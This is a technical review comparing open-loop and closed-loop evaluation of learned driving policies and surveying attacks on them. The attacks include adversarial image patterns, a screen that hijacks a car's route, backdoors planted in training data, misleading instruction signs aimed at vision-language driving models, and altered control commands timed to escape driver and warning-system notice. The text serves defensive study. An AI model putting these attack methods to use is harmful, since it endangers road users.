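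Doubts about displacement errors began with nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a small network that received the car's past path and speed but no camera or laser data. Its average L2 error was about 20% lower than that of methods that used such sensor data. One reason is that continuing as before is nearly always right in simple straight driving, and about 75% of nuScenes scenes involve such driving, according to *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark designed to replace displacement errors.

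Policies with cameras relied on the same shortcut. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) concluded that the car's own speed, acceleration and yaw angle largely determined the predicted trajectories. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), setting the speed input to zero raised the L2 error of VAD, a well-known camera-based policy, by more than 800%. A low error on this data therefore doesn't prove that a policy is using its camera images.

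The broadest direct comparison is in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, where Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) ran 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned, in the nuPlan simulator. They found almost no correlation between average displacement error and closed-loop score.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, examined newer policies on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The benchmark's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. Across seven methods, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between L2 error and driving score, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. However, the seven pairs of values they print give −0.14. With only seven methods, a correlation weaker than about 0.79 in either direction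 can't be distinguished from chance, so this result is weaker evidence than the one from 83 planners. Even so, UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 m, and the second-worst driving score.

Other results do show some link between displacement error and closed-loop driving. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which uses more varied scenes than nuScenes, the policy with the largest L2 error also drove worst in closed loop, although the policy with the smallest error did not drive best. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Waymo in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell together as models of one design grew. Displacement error may therefore help identify a very poor policy or track progress within one family of models, but it can mislead even within a family. In *Lao Siji*, longer training on recorded drives gave the best displacement error of its group and added the most at-fault failures, though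 the change in overall score was too small to be statistically clear.

Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues found the opposite relationship in closed-loop simulations, where VaVAM's plans lay a median of 1.2 m from the human path in runs that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in runs that were completed. They then smoothed the middle of each plan without moving its endpoint, which changed the average displacement error by only 3 cm but raised the closed-loop score from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. Before the smoothing, 44% of the planned points exceeded a limit on acceleration, jerk or turning rate, so the controller had been given motions that a car could hardly perform.

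Guan and colleagues give more general reasons for the disagreement. Open-loop tests keep the policy in situations that a human driver created, so it doesn't have to deal with its own mistakes as it does in closed loop. Open-loop tests also often penalise a safe alternative to the human's choice, and other road users don't react to the policy's actions. Closed-loop results depend on the controller and the simulator. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators.

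An open-loop test of the policy will not detect an injected error if the attacker alters the command after the policy has computed it.

### Better scores, and what they predict

NAVSIM replaces distance from the human path with simulated consequences. It lets a simple vehicle model follow the planned trajectory for four seconds and computes

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}.$$

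NC is no at-fault collision, DAC is staying on the drivable area, TTC is time to collision, C is comfort and EP is progress along the route. A failure in NC or DAC can reduce the whole score to zero. The benchmark filters out easy scenes, which lowered the score of a car that held its speed and heading from 79% to 22%, while the human score rose from 91% to 95%.

Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the Bench2Drive driving score, across eight methods that also differed in sensors, network and training data. The best single predictor was progress, at 0.83. The collision term reached only 0.45, but all eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, which made any effect hard to detect. Bench2Drive also penalises slow driving. A policy called SafeDrive, for example, ranked only fifth in driving score although it was the best of the eight on all three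 safety terms. A high correlation with the driving score is therefore weaker evidence about safety than it looks.

The method of Cao and colleagues comes closer to testing what an injected deviation does to a car. After making a first four-second plan, the policy must plan again from artificial camera views up to 2 m to either side of the human's position. The final score gives most weight to views near where the first plan would have taken the car. A policy loses points if it cannot steer back from an offset, a situation that an ordinary open-loop test never creates. The two-stage score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single stage. However, *LaWanle* (2026) criticizes the method because the views are rendered in advance, so the policy never encounters a scene that its own plan produced.

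### What attack studies count as success

*Adversarial Driving* defines an attack as successful if it changes the steering by more than random noise of the same strength does. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, noise at one strength changed the output by 0.002 on average, and the attack changed it by 0.48. Under attack, the simulated car left the road within seconds. But the threshold is low enough that another attack could exceed it with a change too small or too brief to matter.

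*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed thresholds instead. It counts an attack on a camera image as successful if the steering output changes by more than 3.5, 14, 21 or 28 degrees in the intended direction, and it sets similar thresholds for speed, from 4.6 to 32.2 km/h. The reported success rate depends largely on the threshold chosen. Against one policy, the same attack succeeded on 96.3% of images at 3.5 degrees and on 45.4% at 28 degrees.

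Even the lowest of these thresholds, 3.5 degrees, is high for a motorway. If it refers to the front wheels, it is seven times the error that takes the example car to the line in 0.96 s, so many dangerous errors would count as failed attacks. At 10 m/s, closer to the urban driving in the study, an error of 3.5 degrees would move the same car 0.9 m sideways in about the same time. If the threshold refers to the steering wheel, which typically turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels, the car would still reach the line in 1.4 s at 25 m/s. All these calculations assume that the error persists, and a test on separate recorded images cannot show that it does.

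Other studies measure the outcome of an attack. In *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues altered steering commands in simulation and counted an attack as successful only if the car hit another vehicle side-on. They counted a crash into the roadside barrier or the back of another car as a failure because the attacker had not intended it. The success rate therefore measures how well the attacker controls the result and understates how often the car crashes.

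Closed-loop benchmarks can also be lenient. In the AlpaSim simulator, a run fails if the car has an at-fault collision, leaves the road, or leaves a 4 m corridor around the recorded route. Even if the corridor extends only 2 m to either side, the centre of the example car could move 2 m off the route before the corridor rule applied, which would put the car 1.1 m over the line.

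## How can a learned policy be made to output wrong controls?

An attacker can make a learned policy output wrong steering commands by altering what the camera sees, planting a hidden reaction in the policy during training, or placing text in the scene that a vision-language model treats as an instruction. Because the wrong command comes from the policy itself, the controller follows it and the residual stays near zero. Researchers have tried such attacks on recorded images, in simulators and on small robot cars, but none of the experiments below attacked a full-size car on a road.

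### Why a steering angle fails differently from a label

Research on altered inputs began with image classifiers, which score every label in a fixed list and choose the one with the highest score. A small change to the image shifts the scores, but the classifier's answer changes only when a different label scores highest.

A policy that outputs a steering angle performs regression, producing a number on a continuous scale. Almost any change to the image moves this number slightly, so there is no natural threshold for counting an attack as successful. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had to set their own thresholds for the UniAda attack.

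How much an error matters also depends on how long it lasts. A large error in a single image may have little effect, because the policy receives a new image a fraction of a second later and can steer back, but a lasting bias in one direction is dangerous.

The attacker's choice is also simpler than with a classifier. In *Adversarial Driving*, Wu and colleagues point out that a regression output can only go up or down, which for steering means right or left. The output may also show no sign of the attack. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a faint pattern makes a classifier mistake one dog breed for another, and its confidence drops from 42% to 27%. In their driving example, a faint pattern changes the steering angle from 0.1 to 21 degrees, but the policy outputs only the angle, so there is no confidence score to check.

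Faint patterns work because their effects add up. For small changes, the shift in the output is roughly

$$m(x+\tau)-m(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\tau_i,$$

where m is the policy, x is the image and τ is the pattern added to it. τᵢ is the change to the i-th pixel value, and gᵢ is the sensitivity of the output to that value. Random changes partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of n. Changes that all push the output the same way grow with n itself. The images that Wu and colleagues used contain 153,600 values, so a directed pattern should be several hundred times as effective as noise of the same strength. In their tests, it was about 700 times as effective at the lowest strength and about 90 times at the highest.

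In 2019, Boloor and colleagues attacked an end-to-end policy with shadows that a person could see. In 2021, Wu and colleagues drove a simulated car off the road using patterns too faint to notice. Their attack needed a new pattern for every image, which requires the policy's weights and the live camera picture. A single fixed pattern of the same strength moved the steering by 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.48 for the tailored patterns, and making it stronger hardly increased the effect. If that scale covered 0.6 radians to each side, 0.11 would still be almost 4 degrees, a very large error at motorway speed.

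### One pattern for steering and speed

Earlier attacks mostly targeted steering alone. Zhang and colleagues looked for one faint pattern per driving clip that would make the policy steer right and increase speed in as many of the clip's images as possible. They used 14 urban clips of 15 to 66 images each, seven from the CARLA simulator and seven from real cars. They had full access to the weights of the three policies they attacked. The patterns changed each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255 in the simulated clips and 5 out of 255 in the real ones.

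| Policy | Clips | Mean steering error | Mean speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | Simulated | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | Simulated | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | Real | 3.54° | 11.0 km/h |

The last row differs from the others in its policy as well as its use of real footage, so its smaller errors can't be attributed to the footage alone. MotionTransformer also receives optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture has moved since the previous image, and the experimenters did not alter that input. Optical flow comes from the same camera, so an attacker who altered the camera stream would probably alter both inputs. MotionTransformer's mean steering error also varied widely between clips, from 0.74 to 8.15 degrees.

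Targeting both steering and speed made the attack on each stronger. Against CILRS, the mean steering error was 23.7 degrees when the pattern targeted steering alone and 29.2 degrees when it targeted both. The speed error also makes the steering error worse for the car. At 10 m/s, an extra 22 km/h would multiply the sideways acceleration from a given steering angle by 2.6, and the policy is less likely to slow the car because the altered image also corrupts its choice of speed.

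These are open-loop results, and the speed errors were converted from model outputs rather than measured. The experimenters also tested each pattern on the clip they had computed it from, so the results don't show how well it would work on an unfamiliar road. Patterns made for CILRS had much less effect on CILR, although the two designs are closely related. Both designs date from 2019, so the large errors in the table are weak evidence about current policies.

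### Altered inputs on a moving robot

Nguyen and colleagues ran their attacks while a robot was driving. The robot's network turned each camera image into a target point on the track, and a simple controller steered towards that point. Each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack, and there were ten runs for each kind of attack.

On the robot's own scale, steering deviated by 0.018 on average without an attack. Random noise in the image raised this to 0.20, a faint pattern computed in one step to 0.27, and an artificial road picture in place of the camera image to 0.34. The projected lane lines mentioned earlier were about as effective as the one-step pattern, although they required no access to the robot's software. A pattern refined over ten steps raised the deviation to 0.42. Computing that pattern on the robot's own processor cut the number of images it handled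 per second by 68.5%, so the network was also working with older images. The delay probably explains only a small part of the deviation, because an attack that only delayed the images cut the rate by 75% and produced a deviation of 0.067.

These numbers are difficult to turn into a path. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how far the robot strayed, and the published figures come from a robot model whose wheels let it move in any direction, so the bicycle model does not apply. The experiment does show that altered images can disturb a moving machine's steering for several seconds, even though the policy keeps receiving new images.

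### A wrong destination instead of a crash

Most attack studies try to force a crash or a lane departure. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, tried to take the victim to the wrong place while it drove normally. In their simulations, a car about 12 m ahead of the victim carried a screen on its rear and changed the pattern according to how the victim responded.

The hijacking tests used 13 routes in CARLA, each with three false destinations, beyond one, two or three intersections. The attacked policies were SimLingo, a vision-language driving model, and TCP, a smaller network without a language component. A hijacking succeeded if the vehicle came within about 6 m of the false destination before a time limit. With each policy, hijacking succeeded on 34 of the 39 resulting routes.

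Success became less likely with each added intersection. Across both policies, 25 of 26 attempts succeeded with one intersection, 23 with two and 20 with three. If each intersection carried about the same risk of failure, a trip with ten of them would succeed about four times in ten. The true rate may be higher, because some failures were simulator crashes. Many of the successful trips were short, and in the case that Sun and colleagues describe in detail, the hijacking was complete after two seconds.

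The victim's steering changed in the intended direction after about three quarters of the pattern changes, compared with about half expected by chance. A policy may also tend to follow the car in front, whatever that car's screen shows. The published simulations do not include runs behind the same car with a blank screen, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the patterns.

A wrong route is hard to notice from the motion of the car. Compared with cars assigned the same route, hijacked cars braked hard less often and followed slightly gentler curves, although they failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs. A hijacked car that stays in its lane and follows its own plan has a small cross-track error and a normal lane margin, so only a comparison with the assigned route reveals that it is on the wrong street. Both policies received navigation data along with the camera image,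 but the attack usually overrode it.

Sun and colleagues also tested the patterns on a small indoor car, using a phone as the screen. The car could steer up to 60 degrees each way and was supposed to drive straight. Without a pattern, its average steering angle was within 1.5 degrees of zero. A pattern for turning left moved the average to 20.5 degrees left, and patterns for turning right moved it to between 10 and 13 degrees right. This supports the claim that a displayed pattern can control the direction of steering, but the car was not following a route, so the test does not show that a pattern can divert a car from one.

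### Text that a model takes as an instruction

A vision-language model can read words in an image and is trained to follow written instructions, but it cannot reliably distinguish an operator's instructions from words on a sign. *CHAI*, a study of printed signs with misleading instructions, reports an attack success rate of 81.8% against DriveLM, a driving model that reasons about a scene in words.

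This kind of failure resembles a classifier's. When the model decides in words between turning, stopping and driving on, the sign either changes the decision or has no effect. A wrong decision produces a complete manoeuvre rather than a slightly wrong angle, and the rest of the system may carry it out smoothly. A success rate is therefore more informative here than for a steering angle, but it does not measure how far the car would leave its path. That depends on how the system turns the answer into a trajectory and how long the sign stays in view. At 25 m/s, the example car passes a sign two seconds after it becomes legible at 50 m. That is enough time to start a wrong turn, but a policy that plans 20 times a second may recover from a smaller error once the sign is behind it.

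Ignoring text would not solve the problem, because cars must obey temporary speed limits and diversion signs, and an attack on a vision-language model can work without readable words. SimLingo's ability to reason in language did not protect it in simulations by Sun and colleagues, where it was exactly as easy to hijack as the policy without a language component.

### Triggers planted in training

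A backdoor is a hidden reaction that a model learns from manipulated training data. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. An attacker who targets a classifier usually wants one wrong label, and testers can examine the possible labels one by one. They cannot do this with continuous controls, where a wrong action must also last for many time steps before it moves the car far.

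Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, used the movements of nearby cars as the trigger. They assumed that the attacker works for a company that labels training data, and they manipulated 10% of the recorded drives. The attacked agents learned from recordings by reinforcement learning, which favors actions with high rewards. One attack, in the MetaDrive simulator, was designed to make the agent turn sharply left when two cars overtook it at the same time, one on each side.

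Without the trigger, the best-performing kind of agent reached its destination in every run on easy maps. With it, the agent failed in every run on easy, medium and hard maps. The backdoor also had a side effect on hard maps, where the manipulated agent failed in 33% of runs without the trigger, compared with 18% for a clean agent. A trigger that required one car to brake while the other overtook was less reliable, and agents failed in 56% to 90% of runs with it.

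The results were also weaker for a simple agent that imitates recorded actions, which is closer to the way many driving policies learn. On easy maps, the trigger raised its failure rate from 33% to 90%. On hard maps, it failed in 31% of runs with the trigger and 35% without it. It is uncertain how well the attack would work on a policy trained by imitation in complex traffic. The simulator also gave the agents tidy descriptions of their surroundings instead of camera images, so they never had to recognise the trigger in raw sensor data.

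Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, planted a backdoor in a different part of the system, the video-generating network on which the VaVAM policy bases its plans. This network predicts how the scene will develop, and a separate action module plans waypoints from its internal representation of the prediction. They manipulated only the video network's training data. In 5% of the clips (about 1,400 of 28,130), an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet was visible in the first four images and missing from the next four, which trained the network to predict that such riders disappear.

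In tests with the rider visible throughout the input, the predicted images contained no rider in 92.5% of cases. In 90.3%, the policy chose to drive on when it should have slowed down, given way or stopped. Both errors occurred in 86.2%. The policy therefore chose to drive on in 93% of the cases where the rider was missing from the prediction and in 55% of those where the rider remained. An engineer who checked only the predicted video would miss some of the unsafe plans.

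The wrong output here is an ordinary plan to continue, which would be correct on an empty road. Displacement error would detect it poorly, because the experimenters inserted the rider into recordings in which the human driver had no reason to slow down. A policy that ignores the rider may therefore match the recording better than one that brakes. Shuai and colleagues instead sorted the plans into safe and unsafe actions. This turns a regression output back into a classification and does not show how close the car would come to the rider. The test was also open-loop, with no real rider and no moving car.

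### Would the attacks work on a production car?

Many production cars have radar as well as cameras, and some have an emergency braking system with its own sensor. How much these extra sensors help against an attack depends on whether it corrupts the car's perception of the scene or only its response.

| Study | Type of test | What other sensors could contribute | What independent braking could prevent |
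|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (steering and speed) | Open-loop, simulated and real images | Radar is unaffected by altered pixels | A collision with the car ahead, but not a lane departure |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Small robot at 1–2 m/s | A map could contradict projected lane lines | Nothing, unless an obstacle is in the way |
| Sun and colleagues | Closed-loop simulation; small indoor car | Satellite positioning and a map could reveal the wrong turn | Nothing, because the car drives safely |
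| Chen and colleagues (traffic as trigger) | Closed-loop simulation | Little, because the nearby cars are real | Neither a sharp turn out of the lane nor unwanted braking |
| Shuai and colleagues | Open-loop, edited real images | Radar or a laser scanner could detect the rider | Possibly a collision with the rider |

The judgements in the two right-hand columns follow from how each attack works. Nobody in these studies tested them on a production car.

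An independent brake is most useful against BadDreamer, because the rider is physically there and only the policy's prediction is wrong. It is least useful against the traffic trigger, because the camera, radar and laser scanner would all correctly detect two cars overtaking. The fault is in the policy's reaction, so extra sensing does not correct it.

Adding sensors helps only if the system compares their data. A single network that receives all the data may learn to rely mostly on the camera, as SimLingo and TCP did when they left the assigned route. Separate sensors can also fail in the same way. Sun and colleagues cite research in which physical objects caused matching errors in a camera and a laser scanner. However, extra components can reduce an attack's effect. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which attacks that hid more than 70% of objects from a detector sometimes had no effect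 on the complete driving system, because tracking, planning and control compensated for the missing detections.

The attacks also differ in how much access they need. An attacker using the pattern of Zhang and colleagues needs the policy's weights and control of the digital image inside the car. Someone with that much access might find it easier to change the steering command itself. Attacks that use a projector, a sign or a screen on another car need no access to the target car. Sun and colleagues showed that the attacker may not need the exact weights either. Patterns made for one version of TCP led a second version along the whole false route in all four cases tested, and a third version along at least 79% of each route. However, the three versions were closely related, and a manufacturer's policy may be less similar to anything the attacker can study.

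### Defences inside the model

Defences can clean the images before the policy sees them, or limit what the policy learns from manipulated data. The measured effects are modest.

| Defence | Attack | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring sharp image details | Route hijacking of TCP | 13 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Smoothing recorded trajectories before training | Backdoor, sudden braking | 100% | 21–31% |
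| Smoothing recorded trajectories before training | Backdoor, sharp left turn | 100% | 100% |
| Limiting the influence of each training example | Backdoor, both actions | 100% | 100% |

Sun and colleagues tested the blurring, which targets areas with unusually sharp contrast, where artificial patterns tend to stand out. The improvement is smaller than the table suggests. In the four runs where the attack failed only with the defence, the victim covered 98 to 99% of the false route and drifted off it just before the end. Even if the defence had no effect, all four changes would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The attacker also had not adapted the patterns to the defence, and the published results do not show whether the blurring made normal driving worse.

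Stronger methods of cleaning the image take longer. The blurring adds about 11 ms per image, during which the example car travels 0.27 m. Sun and colleagues estimate that rebuilding the whole image with a generative network takes about 200 ms, during which the car travels 5 m. A policy that plans 20 times a second needs a new image every 50 ms. Nguyen and colleagues left out defences partly because the more demanding ones needed more computing power than their robots had. They propose adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training data, but did not measure its effect.

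Chen and colleagues found that smoothing the training data worked against the traffic-triggered backdoor for braking but not for steering. They suggest that a turn is harder to counter because it involves both steering and speed. The difference in free space may also contribute, because a weakened turn can still take the car across a margin of less than a metre, while a weakened braking reaction may let it continue to its destination. The method in the last row, which also adds random noise during training, failed, probably because the manipulated examples' effect on the network was not clearly different from that of the other examples.

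Ordinary validation will not find a backdoor unless the trigger is in the test data. The manipulated VaVAM models had nearly the same image quality and planning error on clean clips as the unmodified model. Varied traffic in a simulator can expose a crude backdoor. In a simpler version of the attack by Chen and colleagues, similar traffic without the exact trigger, such as a single overtaking car, caused failures in 78 to 100% of runs. In the full version, such traffic caused failures in at most 13% of runs, which is no higher than the ordinary failure rate on the harder maps.

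The training data may be a better place to look. In the traffic attack, the attacker changes the recorded steering but not the recorded motion, so a bicycle model could flag drives in which the two don't match. In the BadDreamer clips, a rider is close to the car in one image and gone in the next, and an object tracker could detect the disappearance. Such checks work without knowledge of the trigger and add no delay while the car is driving, but an attacker who knew about them could try to make the manipulated recordings consistent.

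## What happens when commands are altered after the policy?

An attacker can alter the steering command without changing the policy's inputs. The policy still receives correct data about the road, so it steers back once the car starts to drift. The danger depends on how much steering the attacker can add, how long the error lasts and how much room the car has.

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues argued in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that attacks on a learned agent's actions can be as harmful as attacks on its inputs. Much of the early research on action attacks used toy control problems, where a wrong action lowers the score in a game. Later experiments tested complete driving systems in simulated traffic.

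### Overtaking with altered steering

In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, a simulated car drives along a motorway at 16 m/s and has 25 s to overtake six cars travelling at 6 m/s. The attacker is a trained network that tries to make the car hit another one side-on. Ten times a second, it can add an error of up to the budget ε to the steering adjustment.

The experiment compares the CARLA simulator's built-in autopilot, which is modular, with an end-to-end agent and the feature-fused agent, which has a learned controller under a conventional planner. When not attacked, all three completed the task without a collision in 30 test episodes.

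With the largest budget, ε = 1, the end-to-end agent's average reward per episode fell by 84%, from 345.76 to 55.28. The reward gives points for following the planned path at the target speed and deducts them for collisions and for driving onto the shoulder, so it does not measure how far the car strayed. The car reliably hit the first of the six cars it met, so much of the lost reward is probably what it would have earned had it kept driving.

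A weaker attacker that sensed only the car's motion, not the traffic, was slightly less successful and less consistent, but it still caused side collisions.

Most of the change in the agent's reward and the attacker's success came between budgets of 0.25 and 0.75. Wu and colleagues infer that the agent tolerates errors up to a threshold in this range and loses control of the situation above it.

Even the lower end of this range is large in physical terms. In the 2023 workshop version of the study, Wu and colleagues give the car's maximum steering angle as 70 degrees, about twice the 0.6 radians assumed in earlier examples. If the later tests kept that angle, a budget of 0.25 could turn the wheels by 1.75 degrees in one step and, without any correction, by 3.3 degrees in two. At 16 m/s, a car with the example car's wheelbase would then exceed the sideways acceleration up to which the bicycle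 model is reliable. An agent that copes with this budget steers hard against the attack.

The way the commands add up partly explains the threshold. The agent's adjustment lies between −1 and 1. If the attacker pushes to the right with the full budget ε, the agent can cancel the push and has 1 − ε left to steer back to the left. At ε = 1 it has nothing left, so it can let the wheels return to straight ahead but cannot turn the car back towards its path.

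At ε = 0.5, however, the agent still has half of its 70-degree steering range, far more than a motorway correction needs. Its driving deteriorates well before it runs out of steering range, so delay is probably the larger problem. The agent responds only after the car starts to turn, and its corrections then pass through the smoothing filter.

### Which design stays closest to its path?

The ranking of the three designs depends on the attack budget. With a small budget, the modular agent follows its path well and the feature-fused agent remains stable. The end-to-end agent is imprecise, and is somewhat imprecise even without an attack. With a large budget, the end-to-end agent performs best, the modular agent becomes highly vulnerable, and the feature-fused agent deteriorates sharply once the budget passes a threshold.

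This end-to-end agent copes best, but it still loses 84% of its reward and reliably collides at full budget. The ranking is based on deviation from the planned path, and an overtaking car can hit the car beside it after a fairly small deviation.

The workshop version had found the modular agent more resilient overall. It compared only the modular and end-to-end agents, with ten runs at each of 13 budgets from 0 to 1.2. Side collisions became the usual outcome when the average injected error exceeded about 0.6 for the modular agent and 0.5 for the end-to-end agent. With so few runs, a difference of 0.1 is weak evidence that the modular agent is more resilient.

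Successful attacks caused a collision in 1.14 s on average against the modular agent and 0.87 s against the end-to-end agent. The fastest took 0.9 s and 0.3 s, respectively. Both averages are shorter than 1.25 s, which Wu and colleagues cite as the best human reaction time in complex traffic. At 16 m/s, the car travels about 18 m in 1.14 s and 14 m in 0.87 s.

Feedback control may explain the modular agent's precision. According to Wu, Lou and colleagues, in *Effects of Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks on Autonomous Driving Agents*, its PID controller adjusts the commands as soon as the car's heading departs from the path. The end-to-end agent learned to maximise a weighted sum of several goals and tends to give up some precision for speed. The modular agent's weakness at large budgets is harder to explain. A controller with fixed gains can overshoot when its corrections arrive late or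 reach their limit, but the comparison does not show whether this is the cause.

If the controller provides the precision, dividing the software into modules is not enough. *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a University of Waterloo thesis, studies a design in which one network finds the lane and another predicts the steering angle. It concludes that modularity does not necessarily make a system robust, because errors can enter at several interfaces and carry through to the steering. Its tests altered images rather than commands, but a learned steering predictor of this kind also lacks the explicit path feedback that helped Wu and colleagues' modular agent.

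An advantage of a learned agent is that engineers can retrain it. Wu and colleagues continued training the end-to-end agent under attacks of varying strength. It then stayed closer to its path when attacked, but strayed further than before when not attacked, because it had lost some of its normal driving skill. They avoided this by keeping the original network and adding another for use under attack, but the car then had to detect when an attack was under way. Their 2025 design adds a learned correction to the modular agent's feedback, and they report up to 78% less path deviation under attack.

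The effect of an error also depends on where in the chain it occurs. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) replaced the aim angle, a network output that guides the steering, with a constant left turn in two CARLA agents, NEAT and TCP. Neither car left its lane, because hand-written rules in both agents overruled the network and supplied the steering commands instead. With TCP's rules switched off, misleading patterns in the camera image caused a lane violation, which they had not done with the rules on.

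For TCP, rules based on satellite positioning alone made steering attacks impossible at 30% or more of the locations in one of the simulator's towns. These rules give no such guarantee at the many other locations, and Sun and colleagues did lead TCP along false routes. The rules also cannot help if the error is introduced after they are applied, as it is in the experiments by Wu and colleagues.

### How long before the car is in danger?

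Three years before the comparison of designs, Zhou and colleagues measured times to hazard on openpilot. They connected version 0.8.9 to the CARLA simulator and had the car drive at 60 mph (27 m/s) toward a slower one. They altered the acceleration, braking or steering commands, alone or in combination, but stayed within the limits of openpilot's safety checks, which were 2 m/s² for acceleration, 3.5 m/s² for braking and 0.25 degrees for a steering change.

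The simulations covered six kinds of alteration in four traffic scenarios, with 60 runs of each combination, for a total of 1,440 runs. A run was hazardous if the car came too close to the one ahead, braked to a stop on an open road or left its lane. Of all runs, 83.4% were hazardous and 44.5% ended in an accident. Without an attack, there were no hazards.

| Altered command | Runs with a hazard | Runs with an accident | Mean time to hazard |
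|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 67% | 67% | 5.0 s |
| Braking | 96% | 0% | 2.8 s |
| Steering to the left | 38% | 0.4% | 1.3 s |
| Steering to the right | 100% | 100% | 1.4 s |

The remaining runs combined two alterations. With acceleration and steering, every run reached a hazard, after an average of 1.5 s, and ended in an accident. With braking and steering, every run reached a hazard, after an average of 2.8 s, but none ended in an accident.

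The steering and acceleration times are of the same order as the estimates for the example car, about 1 s and 5.5 s. The 2.8 s braking time probably marks an earlier point than a complete stop, because a car braking at 3.5 m/s² needs 7.7 s to stop from 60 mph. The braking runs produced no accidents, but this is weak evidence of safety because the scenarios centred on a car ahead, and a real motorway also has traffic behind.

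The difference between left and right comes from the test road. The car started in a lane close to the right-hand guardrail, on a road that curved to the left. A steering error to the right therefore had to move the car only a short distance to reach the guardrail, and the curve made the error worse. The overall figure of 83.4% depends on such details and on testing each alteration an equal number of times, so it cannot be used to estimate risk on the road.

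openpilot raised an alert in only four of the 1,440 runs, and its forward collision warning never sounded. Zhou and colleagues explain that the warning depends on how hard the software tries to brake, and braking stayed below the threshold. This is a weakness in the warning's design, since it can stay silent while the gap is closing.

The simulated driver, who took 2.5 s to act on an alert or an anomaly, prevented one hazard in the whole set. For steering, the average hazard came more than a second before the driver could respond. For acceleration, five seconds would have been long enough, but the driver watched only for alerts, excessive commands and speeding, and the altered commands stayed within normal limits. A real driver might notice the car ahead getting closer, so the result for acceleration is probably too pessimistic.

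Larger alterations were easier for the driver to notice. When Zhou and colleagues allowed 2.4 m/s² of acceleration, the driver prevented the original hazard in 83% of the acceleration runs. But the intervention created a new hazard in 67% of the runs, for example by leaving the car stationary in its lane.

### Why timing matters more than size

Doubling a steering error shortens the time a car takes to leave its lane by only about 30%. The space around the car varies much more. The lane beside it may be empty one moment and occupied the next, so the same error can be harmless or cause a collision.

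Jha's *Design and Assessment of Safe Autonomous Vehicles* describes DriveFI, a project that searched for dangerous accidental faults in Baidu's Apollo driving system. The 41 fault types included steering, throttle and brake commands forced to their minimum or maximum, and perception errors such as a missing obstacle. Testing every fault at every moment of a drive would have taken about two years.

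DriveFI first predicts which faults are worth testing. A statistical model, learned from recorded runs, represents how each variable in the software influences the others. The researchers can then force one variable to a wrong value in the model and compute the commands that would probably follow. A motion model predicts where those commands would take the car, and a safety measure compares the free distance with the distance the car needs to stop:

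$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}.$$

If δ falls below zero, the car can no longer stop in time, and DriveFI runs the fault in a full simulation.

The example car shows how the danger of a fault depends on δ. With full braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 39 m to stop from 25 m/s. An unwanted acceleration of 2 m/s² for one second takes it 1 m further and raises its speed to 27 m/s, from which it needs 45.6 m to stop. The fault uses up about 7.5 m of margin. If δ was 40 m beforehand, the car can still stop in time, but if δ was only 5 m, it can no longer avoid a collision by braking.

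The search took four hours and identified 561 faults predicted to cause a collision. Random testing found none. In simulation, 460 of the 561 faults (82%) caused the predicted hazard, so the predictions were useful but somewhat too pessimistic. Jha's totals combine perception faults with command faults, so they do not show how dangerous altered commands are by themselves.

Zhou and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison between the timing and size of alterations. They repeated their experiment with different methods for choosing when an alteration starts and how long it lasts. The larger commands in these tests were 2.4 m/s² for acceleration, 4 m/s² for braking and 0.5 degrees for steering.

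| Start | Duration | Size | Runs with a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, 0.5–2.5 s | Larger | 39.8% |
| Random | 2.5 s | Larger | 53.5% |
| Matched to traffic | Random, 0.5–2.5 s | Larger | 26.9% |
| Matched to traffic | Matched to traffic | Larger | 76.6% |
| Matched to traffic | Matched to traffic | Smaller | 83.4% |

With commands of the same size, matching their start and duration to the traffic raised the share of hazardous runs from 53.5% to 76.6%. Reducing the size of the commands, by half for steering, raised the share further, mainly because the simulated driver no longer noticed many of the alterations.

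The duration of an alteration matters at least as much as when it starts. Alterations that began at a critical moment but lasted a random time caused fewer hazards than any other group, including those with a random start. Some of the advantage of the matched runs may come from lasting longer than 2.5 s, since acceleration hazards at 2 m/s² took twice that long to develop on average.

In a sample of the acceleration runs, alterations lasting up to 2.5 s caused no hazard if they began in about the first 24 s. Those that began later caused a hazard only if they lasted at least 1.5 s. The gap to the car ahead was presumably long enough at first for the cruise control to undo the extra speed.

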